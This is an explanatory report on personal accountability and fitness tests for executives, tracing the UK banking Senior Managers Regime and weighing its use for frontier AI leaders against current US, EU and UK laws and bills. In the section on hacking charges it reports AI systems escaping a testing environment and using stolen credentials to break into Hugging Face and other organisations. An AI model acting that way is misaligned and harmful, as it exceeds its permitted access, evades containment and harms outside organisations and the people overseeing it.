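# Personal accountability and fitness tests for the leaders of frontier AI companies

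## What personal accountability regimes are and where they came from

A personal accountability regime is a set of rules that a regulator applies directly to the people who run a company, as well as to the company itself. The best-known is the United Kingdom's regime for banks, created after the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator must approve a British bank's chief executive and chief risk officer before they take up their posts, and can later fine them or bar them from the industry. A document on file lists each person's responsibilities. Other countries have since copied parts of the regime. Whether something similar would suit the leaders of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is a newer question, and most of the evidence on it comes from banking.

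### Who paid for the crisis

By one estimate, the world's major banks incurred more than $320 billion in fines and other costs for misconduct between 2009 and 2016. *Strengthening the link between seniority and accountability* (Allen, 2018), an article for the Bank of England, cites that figure alongside a common complaint at the time that few senior executives had been held personally accountable.

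Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) collapsed in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion of capital to save it. The year before, its board went ahead with buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO after receiving little more than "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from it. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, investigated and took no action against anyone in top management. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) gives the legal reasoning. Directors were not strictly liable, so they could not be punished just because their bank had failed. Nor could they be punished for a bad commercial judgement, unless the process behind it was clearly deficient or no reasonable person could have reached it on what was known at the time. The checks on ABN AMRO were limited, but they were typical of contested takeovers, and no code existed to measure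 them against.

At HBOS, which failed the same month, the FSA investigated only one senior manager, Peter Cummings, the head of the corporate division. It fined him £500,000 and banned him from some roles. It publicly censured Bank of Scotland, the subsidiary that housed the division, but did not fine it. Green (2015), an outside barrister, reviewed the decision to investigate only Cummings in *Report into the FSA's enforcement actions following the failure of HBOS* and found it unreasonable. The FSA had known since December 2008 that the bank's problems went well beyond one division, and Green concluded that it should at least have investigated the chief executive, Andy Hornby, too. Green accepted that this would have been hard, because FSA guidance allowed disciplinary action only on evidence of "personal culpability", which was difficult to find in any one person's conduct at a large bank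 where groups set strategy over several years. Staff also thought such cases extremely hard to win. In Green's view, this explained their caution but did not justify pursuing Cummings alone.

Lord Turnbull, a former member of the parliamentary inquiry into banking, told the House of Lords in October 2013 that his researchers had found one person fined and another who had negotiated an agreement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013). That looks like a slight undercount, since the FSA had already reported fines and bans against individuals at other failed banks, but the total was still small.

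The usual explanation is that no record showed who had been responsible for what. This fits HBOS fairly well but RBS much less well. Everybody knew that the RBS board had approved the takeover, and the FSA could not find a rule that the board had broken by approving it. A better record of responsibilities would have helped very little in that case.

### From approved persons to senior managers

Britain already vetted its bankers before the crisis. Under the Approved Persons Regime, which rested on an Act of 2000, anyone taking up a "controlled function" at a financial firm, including any director or chief executive, needed the FSA's approval. Cummings and Hornby both held such posts.

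In July 2012, after it emerged that traders at several banks had manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, with ten members drawn from both Houses. The Commission's report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), called the Approved Persons Regime "a complex and confused mess". The regime mostly vetted people before they took a job and did little afterwards. It did not specify what each approved person was responsible for, and it was too narrow for the regulator to act against many of those involved in the Libor affair. Top bankers could claim ignorance or say a committee was responsible, and the Commission called the result an "accountability firewall".

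The Commission's main remedy was to assign every key responsibility in a bank to a named senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the decision in committee. In the Commission's words, "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". To avoid a paper exercise, it asked that the formal assignments match who actually held power and influence inside the bank. It also wanted a new criminal offence of reckless management and a reversed burden of proof, so that after a proven breach by the bank, the responsible executive would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. Ministers accepted the reversed burden of proof in 2013 but dropped it two years later, before the new rules began.

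The FSA's report on RBS had suggested a harsher rule, an automatic ban on the directors of any failed bank unless they could show that they had identified and argued against the causes of failure. In 2012 the government consulted on a similar presumption. HM Treasury's *The Government's response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (2013) records that the government dropped the idea on the Commission's advice, while conceding that the Approved Persons Regime had failed. The resulting British system punishes people for how they did their jobs, so a bank can still collapse without any of its executives having broken a rule.

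Parliament passed the legislation in December 2013, and the Senior Managers Regime started for banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms in March 2016. It is run by the two regulators that replaced the FSA. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and markets. Before the regime started, HM Treasury (2015) had proposed extending it to the whole financial industry. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, insurers came fully under the rules in December 2018, almost all other financial firms a year later, and the administrators of benchmarks such as Libor in December 2020.

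"Certification" in the longer name, Senior Managers and Certification Regime, refers to a second tier of people below the top executives who could still do serious harm, such as traders taking large risks. Their employers, rather than regulators, check them and must certify every year that they are fit for their roles. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) counted about 139,000 certified people in June 2025, while in the preceding financial year the PRA approved 1,130 applications for senior posts and the FCA approved 5,264. The government now plans to lighten the rules for both tiers, which bears on whether their benefits have justified the burden.

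### The three tools, and one banker

Three tools do the work in this system, and each acts at a different point in a career.

- **A fitness test before appointment.** The fit and proper test is an assessment of a person's honesty, competence and financial soundness for one particular role. In the UK a role that needs the regulator's approval is a senior management function.
- **Named responsibility in office.** A statement of responsibilities sets out what one senior manager answers for. The firm's responsibilities map shows how all the statements fit together and who reports to whom.
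- **Removal or a ban afterwards.** The regulator can withdraw its approval, or go further and make a prohibition order, which bans the person from some or all regulated roles. US banking agencies have a comparable power in the removal order.

Suppose a mid-sized British bank wants to hire Moira Tennant, a fictional executive, as its chief risk officer. The bank first collects references from her former employers, runs a criminal records check and writes down why it believes she is fit for the post. It then applies to the PRA, which may interview her and has about three months to decide, not counting time spent waiting for any further information it requests. Tennant cannot start until the PRA approves her and the FCA consents.

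Her statement of responsibilities covers the trading desks' risk limits, and the map shows her reporting to the chief executive. Two years later, one desk's profits begin to swing wildly. Allen gives nearly the same example, saying that a senior manager who sees unusually volatile profits should ask the people below for an explanation. Tennant has delegated the monitoring to a deputy, which the rules permit, but she still has to oversee the deputy. She never asks about the swings. The desk then loses £300 million, and it emerges that its traders had been over their limits for months.

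The investigators do not have to work out from old minutes who was responsible for the limits, but they do have to establish that Tennant failed to take reasonable steps, meaning what a person in her role could reasonably be expected to do to prevent the breach. The Bank of England's *Senior Managers Regime* lists the penalties she may face if they succeed, from a public statement about her misconduct to a fine, restrictions on her role or a suspension. If they conclude that she is no longer fit for the post, they can withdraw her approval, which removes her from this job, or issue a prohibition order, which can also keep her out of every other bank in the country.

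### How this differs from a fine, a lawsuit or a sacking

The regulators could also fine Tennant's bank for the same events, but that money would come from the shareholders, some of whom may have bought their shares after the damage was done. A fine on the company also leaves the same people in charge unless someone else removes them.

Civil damages, by contrast, compensate whoever suffered the loss. They require a claimant who can prove an injury, and they come after the harm. When the defendant is a company, the company or its insurer pays. A damages case does not test whether the chief risk officer should manage risk at another firm.

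Dismissal by a board looks more like the third tool, since it removes a person from a post. But the board answers to the owners and acts in their interests, and the person it dismisses may take the same job at a competitor the following month. That is acceptable for most companies. The Financial Services Authority argued in its RBS report that when an ordinary company takes a reckless gamble, the losses fall mainly on those who put up the capital, and shareholders should decide whether to fire anyone. A bank's failure also harms taxpayers and the wider economy, so the public has its own interest in who runs it and how much risk they take. The same reasoning would extend to any other industry whose worst failures mainly harm outsiders, and the case for applying these tools to AI has to start from that reasoning.

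### Versions abroad

Other financial centres adopted the idea, most of them only in part. Australia began with banks in 2018 and now covers insurers and pension funds. According to ASIC and APRA's *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), its regulators do not approve executives but register them on the firm's own declaration of suitability. The same law makes firms hold back at least 40 per cent of an executive's variable pay for four years. Since July 2024, Ireland has required records of responsibility from what Mondaq's *IAF update* describes as a limited range of firms, such as banks and insurers, though the conduct standards in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Individual Accountability Framework* bind people at every regulated firm. Hong Kong's securities regulator used a circular, not a new statute, to tell firms to name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions. Simmons &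 Simmons (2017), in *Hong Kong's 'Manager-in-Charge' regime*, read this as creating no new civil or criminal liability. Singapore's central bank issued guidelines that took effect in 2021 and leave firms to work out how to reach the stated outcomes.

All of these regimes include, in some form, a record of who is responsible for what. Countries have been more willing to leave out or weaken approval by the regulator, and Britain itself is now moving some way towards the Australian model. A legislature interested in AI companies could also adopt one tool without the others.

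### The companies that train frontier models

There are very few frontier AI developers. The American ones are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and most of the rest are Chinese, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. British financial regulators handle thousands of applications each year, but a regulator of frontier AI would oversee perhaps a few dozen senior people and could get to know each of them well. However, a regulator outside the United States or China would mostly deal with local subsidiaries, whose managers do not decide what the parent company trains. British bank rules partly address this problem with a senior management function for someone who works elsewhere in the corporate group but has significant influence over the regulated firm, as Allen describes.

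Founders lead many of these companies, and some are very hard to remove. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, although neither is chief executive. This makes them controllers, meaning people whose shares or votes give them significant influence whether or not they hold an executive post. Control can also come from personal support. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He had no controlling stake, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

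Frontier developers also make many important decisions before any customer sees a product, whereas banks do most of their damage through what they lend, sell and trade. These decisions include how large a model to train, which dangerous abilities to test it for, how well to guard it against theft, and whether to use it inside the company, for instance to work on the code for its successor. A lawsuit generally has to wait until somebody has been hurt, but an approval requirement or a statement of responsibilities can apply to the person making these decisions before the model is released.

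## What the law and current proposals say about AI executives

The people who run frontier AI developers do not need a regulator's approval in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom, and the main AI statutes impose their duties and fines on the company. An executive who makes a reckless safety decision faces only the general law: criminal statutes written with human wrongdoers in mind, consumer protection rules and lawsuits. Many of the current bills came out of the debate over who should be held responsible after AI agents hacked a series of outside organisations in 2026.

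### Hacking charges and the problem of intent

OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that one of its AI systems had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. The system was looking for information it needed to finish a task. Anthropic later reported that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests, and Meta and Google made similar disclosures. Lawyers interviewed in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) disagreed about whether these incidents could lead to criminal charges.

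Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the OpenAI incident, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. But no employee did those things. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly access a computer without authorisation. It also covers some reckless damage, but only after an intentional break-in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not look to the current statute for such a charge.

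Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, thinks that defence is getting weaker. The first company could say it didn't know its agents would behave like this, but no company can say so after a second, third or fourth incident. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department does have statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Both were talking about companies, but to convict an executive, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the executive personally knew how the agents might behave. A similar difficulty had deterred the Financial Services Authority from pursuing more than one manager at HBOS.

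Finding evidence about individuals may be easier this time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A British bank regulator would want to know which senior manager received those warnings and what that person did next. No American agency supervises AI developers in this way. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September, and its director, Kash Patel, suggested that it would focus on people who build models intending to commit a crime.

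Civil law can reach further. Ohm told the same hearing that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act under its ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, and that victims could sue under state law, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The FTC sometimes names an executive along with the company. After a data breach at the alcohol delivery firm Drizly, its 2023 order bound the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, as well as the company. If he runs another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he has to set up a security programme there. The order did not bar him from any job, but it is a rare American case of a technology executive having a personal duty that continues at the next employer.

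### Statutes that bind the company

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, summarizes what the laws have in common as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Their officers don't have to sign the framework or vouch for it. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and share the reports at least once a quarter with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. A director who has read such a report will find it hard to claim ignorance later, but the law sets no penalty for failing to act on it.

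California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required an AI developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance. Financial reporting has had a similar rule since 2002. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company must certify its accounts, and one who wilfully certifies false ones can go to prison for up to 20 years. The head of a listed AI developer must therefore personally vouch for its revenue figures, but SB 53 requires no comparable certification of the company's safety tests.

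New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Here too, it is the developer that must disclose, report and submit to audit.

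The EU's AI Act follows the same pattern for general-purpose models. Its duties fall on the "provider", and the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply, goes a little further. Signatories agree to divide responsibility for severe risks among specific levels of management, including the executives in charge of research and products, which resembles the banks' responsibilities map. But Meta declined to sign, and if a developer ignores its own allocation, only the company risks a fine.

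### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their tools from hacking other systems. President Trump called the pact "morally binding". It carries no penalty for companies that break it or for their directors.

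Several industry leaders attended in person, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said afterwards that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Roll Call quotes the accord: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Amodei called the accord only "a start".

Board oversight is the part of the accord closest to personal accountability, but it will constrain leaders more at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg's own votes elect the directors who would oversee him. The accord also doesn't create an industry body with binding rules, like FINRA for American brokers. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he didn't name any members. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports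 that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and fix the harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

### The FRONTIER Act

The House *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The text of 22 July 2026 does not yet have a bill number. Its main rules would apply to a developer that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for an outside audit every year. Violations would cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

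Individuals have a small role in most of the bill. The auditor must assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. This assumes that somebody senior has the job, but nobody outside the company would vet that person, who would face no penalty for doing the job badly. The developer must also give the Commerce Department a named contact for inquiries, who could be a junior lawyer. The bill requires signatures only from the auditors, who certify their own reports.

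The ownership rules have a similar gap. A privately held developer would have to disclose everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, but the threshold for a publicly traded one would be 50 per cent. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes but owns far less than half of the company, so the rule might miss the industry's clearest example of a controlling shareholder.

The personal penalty is in the emergency provisions. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This broadly means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one at most 90, with renewals. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs someone else to violate it, could face up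 to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Under the bill, a chief executive would commit a crime by telling engineers to keep running a model after the secretary had ordered the developer to stop using it inside the company. But the chief executive would face no personal penalty under the bill for having ignored warnings about the model for the previous year. The bill punishes executives for defying the government, and this kind of defiance is probably the rarest form of executive misconduct.

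The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, which is most of what the three state laws do. States could still enforce criminal laws that apply to everyone. Another House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Such an order would leave the same people in charge of the company.

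### The Hawley-Murphy bill and its neighbours

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, directly addresses the problem of intent. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the bill's introduction in early October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes its two tests for liability. An agent's operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. The Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

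"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is a low bar for a crime, but two days before the announcement Hawley had described liability for reckless design. Murphy said that executives could go to jail. Whether they would depends a good deal on whom the word "developer" covers. It ordinarily means the company, and neither of the reported tests gives a chief executive or head of safety a personal duty. A prosecutor would probably still have to prove what a particular person did or knew. Bailey doubted that an amendment would help much, since hacking laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies.

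Several other American proposals target companies. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The GUARD Act, which that committee passed unanimously on 30 April 2026, does contain criminal penalties, but they fall on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). Forkast reports that Florida's proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would even threaten to dissolve the business.

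### British offences for technology executives

Britain has been more willing to threaten technology executives with personal liability, though mainly over online content. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers social platforms and search services, but only some AI chatbots. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits an offence, such as ignoring the demand, the named manager is also guilty if proved to have failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. Ofcom can also order a platform to fix certain failures to protect children. Disobeying such an order is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and company officers who consented to the offence or whose neglect led to it are also guilty.

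Ofcom's early enforcement targeted companies. In October 2025, it issued its first fine for ignoring an information request, £20,000 against the company behind the American message board 4chan. The company's lawyer had already said it would not pay. A personal charge would also have been hard to enforce, because the people who run 4chan are outside Britain, as are those who run most frontier AI developers.

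In April 2026 MPs also backed amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would make senior technology executives criminally liable if their companies failed to comply with enforcement on intimate images posted without the subject's consent. Platforms would have 48 hours to take such images down. *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that MPs rejected a plan to criminalise the developers of harmful AI chatbots in the same debate. The amendments then went to the House of Lords.

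A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the development of AI systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round human authorities. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says the new offences could bring large fines or imprisonment. Since only people can go to prison, the bill would reach individuals, but only for building a banned system. It would not cover an executive who carelessly trained a permitted model. The bill is unlikely to become law, because private members' bills rarely do without government support.

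Carelessness more readily leads to liability under English private law. Out-Law also reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a business or an individual can be liable for harm from AI that they did not intend. One of its examples is a professional, such as a doctor or an auditor, who fails to use reasonable care and skill. The people who decide how a model is trained do not belong to a regulated profession of that kind.

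### The case for personal liability, and the reply

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that leaders of such companies can make billions from decisions that put the public at risk, while a fine on the company is "just another line item". At Nutrafol he was legally responsible for harm from the product, and that responsibility kept him awake at night. A safety checklist covers the tests that somebody thought of, but a leader with something personal to lose also worries about what is missing from the list and makes sure to hear bad news early.

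In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so, not that he had meant any harm or taken part in the violation. He was fined $250. Courts developed this doctrine under federal food and drug law, and no AI statute has adopted it.

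Tsetis asks for less than this. He would impose consequences on leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, who ignore or underfund their safety teams, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves it to others to decide whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. His evidence is thin, since it consists of one founder's experience of one company, though the rules he wants could hurt his own investments.

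The economist Dean Baker would rather use existing laws. In Resilience's *If the AI executives are driving drunk* (2026), he argues that prosecutors should go after the companies and the people who run them. He does not trust the present federal government to regulate AI sensibly or to prosecute anyone in the public interest, so he looks to the states and to civil suits. In one of his hypothetical cases, an AI system hacks into a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. This case supports his argument much better than the Hugging Face hack does, because state homicide laws commonly cover people who cause a death recklessly, without intending harm. The prosecutor would still have to trace the crash through an agent, a customer and several teams of engineers to a decision by one executive.

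Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is among those who think company liability is enough. He told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for "the creators" of AI to be liable for what they build, and he opposes any exemption for AI labs. Sacks agrees that existing liability law works better than new rules, according to Stanciuc. This approach needs no new agency, and no official has to judge anybody's character. Its weakness is that existing law may not cover some acts by AI agents. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears the law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

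Ohm and Trahan would close that gap with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Victims would win much more easily, and a board facing a large judgment might well dismiss the executive it blamed. But the court would no longer have a reason to ask who decided what, so the company could pay in full without anyone establishing whether its chief executive had ignored a warning.

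None of the laws and proposals below would let a regulator test whether a leader is fit for the job or remove one who is not. Proposals to license safety officers come closer to the banking model, but they are not among the texts covered here.

| Law or proposal | Status | Fitness test | Named responsibility | Personal penalty | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; California's in force, the others from 2027 | None | No statement of what each executive answers for | None; fines fall on the developer | None |
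| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | In force | None | Only in a voluntary code | None; fines fall on the provider | None |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | Independent board oversight | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft of July 2026 | None | Auditor assesses how the developer designates senior staff | Up to 10 years in prison for wilfully defying an emergency order | None |
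| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduced October 2026 | None | None | Possible, for hacking by agents | None |
| CLAIM Act, AI LEAD Act | Proposed | None | None | None; the developer pays damages | None |
| Sobel's superintelligence bill | Introduced; unlikely to pass | None | None | Fine or prison for building a banned system | None |
| Online Safety Act | In force | None | Company names a manager for Ofcom's information demands | Criminal offences for managers and officers | None |
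| Crime and Policing Bill amendments | Sent to the Lords in April 2026 | None | None | Criminal liability over intimate images | None |

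## Whether personal accountability changes what executives do

The case for personal accountability depends on executives taking more care when they personally have something to lose. Economic theory supports this under certain conditions, and so does a study of bankers in nineteenth-century New England. The evidence from Britain's Senior Managers Regime is weaker. Most of the senior managers and firms that answered an official survey said the regime had improved behaviour, but the evaluation built on that survey did not test whether it made banks safer. Regulators have also punished very few executives.

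### Who gains and who pays

When a company is fined, its shareholders bear the loss. The executive who pushed for the decision that led to the fine may have collected a bonus for it years earlier, or sold shares while the price was high, and the fine doesn't recover any of that money.

A simple formula gives the weight that a threatened penalty should have with someone who thinks only about money:

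expected penalty = probability of a sanction × size of the sanction

The threat of a penalty does not deter if the expected penalty is smaller than the gain from breaking the rule. A regulator can try to make detection more likely or punishment more severe, though criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of detection.

Personal penalties would be unnecessary if companies always paid for the harm they caused and could discipline their staff severely enough, because the owners would then have every reason to make their managers careful. In *Should employees be subject to fines and imprisonment given the existence of corporate liability?* (1993), the American scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that the harshest thing a firm can normally do to an employee is dismiss him, which may be too weak a threat if he can cause very large losses. A fine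 or prison sentence from the state can then induce more care than the firm could on its own. By the same logic, state penalties add little where the firm's own threats are already strong enough.

A frontier AI developer may not meet either condition. A serious accident could cause more damage than the company's total assets could cover, and statutory penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation in California. A board also can't easily dismiss a founder who controls the votes that elect its members.

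In an invented example, a developer worth $500 billion can raise its value by 1 per cent by releasing a model before finishing the tests in its safety framework. The founder owns 5 per cent of the shares, and the hired head of safety owns 0.01 per cent. Each possible sanction has a 5 per cent chance: a $100 million fine for the company, a $5 million fine for either person, or a ten-year ban from the industry, imposed by the regulator on either person. A ban would cost the head of safety $8 million a year, the gap between her pay and what she could earn elsewhere.

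| | Founder | Head of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the early release | $250 million | $500,000 |
| Expected cost of the company's fine | $250,000 | $500 |
| Expected cost of a personal fine | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected cost of a ten-year ban | 5 per cent of what running the company is worth to the founder | $4 million |

The company's fine hardly matters to either of them. The personal fine offsets half of the head of safety's gain but only a thousandth of the founder's. The threat of a ban outweighs her gain eight times over. The founder would keep his shares after a ban and lose only the job, so with a 5 per cent chance of a ban, the job would have to be worth more than $5 billion to him for the threat to outweigh his gain. Some founders might value the job that highly, but legislators can't count on it.

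Confiscating the founder's whole gain would not deter him either, because a 5 per cent chance of losing $250 million is an expected loss of only $12.5 million. A fine would have to be $5 billion to cancel the gain, and few courts would approve one that large for a skipped test. Better detection would do more, because if the chance of a sanction rose to 50 per cent, a ban would deter any founder who valued the job at more than $500 million.

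The calculation leaves out shame, the fear of prison, and the rest of the founder's $25 billion stake, which an accident could wipe out. The risk of losing that stake gives him a reason to be careful, probably a stronger one than any fine now in AI law. But he can lose at most $25 billion that way, and a catastrophe could do more harm than that to other people.

British officials have made a similar argument about banks. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026, described the Senior Managers Regime as a safeguard against firms that pursue growth at all costs and treat penalties as "simply a priced risk", according to a summary in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). A company can set money aside for a fine, but it cannot protect its chief executive's career in the same way.

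### Bankers with their own wealth at stake

In *For richer, for poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran used changes in marital property law to isolate the effect of personal exposure. During the nineteenth century, New England states stopped a husband's creditors from taking what his wife had brought into the marriage, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers in the same state could therefore run similar banks while one had much more of his household's wealth at risk, just because he had married before the law changed.

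The researchers compared banks between 1867 and 1880 and found that those whose managers had the newer protection borrowed more relative to their capital and broke lending rules more often. These banks were also more likely to "evergreen" loans, lending more to struggling borrowers to avoid writing off the original loans. They lost more capital and deposits in the long depression that began in 1873. The researchers found no sign that lighter liability had increased investment in the surrounding counties, so the extra risk seems to have brought little benefit.

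This is stronger evidence than an opinion survey, because few people are likely to have timed their weddings around the risk of a bank failure. Benjamin Esty found a compatible result in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (1998), which compared American banks in the early twentieth century. At some banks, shareholders had to contribute extra money if the bank failed, and banks with stricter rules of this kind held fewer risky assets.

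But if the bank failed, creditors could pursue these bankers' and shareholders' wealth without showing that anyone had acted unreasonably. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a British regulator has to prove a breach and a failure to take reasonable steps, so an executive may escape for lack of evidence. The historical studies therefore support automatic financial liability much more directly than they support investigations by a regulator. Britain's abandoned presumption against the directors of failed banks would have been closer to automatic liability.

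### What bankers and supervisors report

The main official study of the British regime is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA surveyed a balanced sample of 140 banks and insurers, and about 120 answered most of the questions. In the survey, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of the firms' governance teams said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The survey also found that 97 per cent of firms said they had built the rules into their ordinary practices to some degree, and some gave examples, such as better handovers between departing and arriving executives.

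The PRA's own supervisors were less enthusiastic. In an internal survey in 2019, about 70 per cent said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

One problem is that the firms were answering their own regulator, which the PRA acknowledged when it urged "a degree of caution". Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, also questioned the survey because its sample covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 institutions the PRA regulated. The sample size is a smaller problem, because if 120 firms chosen at random gave a 95 per cent approval rate, the margin of error would be only about four percentage points. The pressure to give a polite answer is harder to correct for. Everyone interviewed for Reid's article asked to remain anonymous because compliance with the regime was a sensitive subject, which is some evidence of that pressure.

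The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, collected better evidence by surveying bank employees instead of the leaders themselves. Each year it asked them whether senior leaders took responsibility, "especially if things go wrong". The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019, an increase modest enough to be believable. However, some of the change may come from who was answering, since the survey took in more banks over those years, and banks were also changing for other reasons.

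Where the PRA had data on what firms did, the results were less clear. Between 2014 and 2018, banks and insurers reported cutting the variable pay of someone responsible after nearly 400 serious risk events. But the pay rules that require such cuts are older than the Senior Managers Regime, and the PRA could not show that the regime had added anything to them. Firms must also tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. Firms had about 7,850 PRA-approved senior posts, but in about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, a total it called "modest".

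The rules applied to banks first and to insurers and other financial firms later, which made a stronger test possible. A researcher could compare losses or customer complaints, for example, at firms already covered with those at firms not yet covered. The comparison would be rough, because banks and insurers are quite different, but it would at least separate the regime's effect from general trends. The PRA's evaluation did not make this comparison and relied instead on surveys, interviews and regulatory data.

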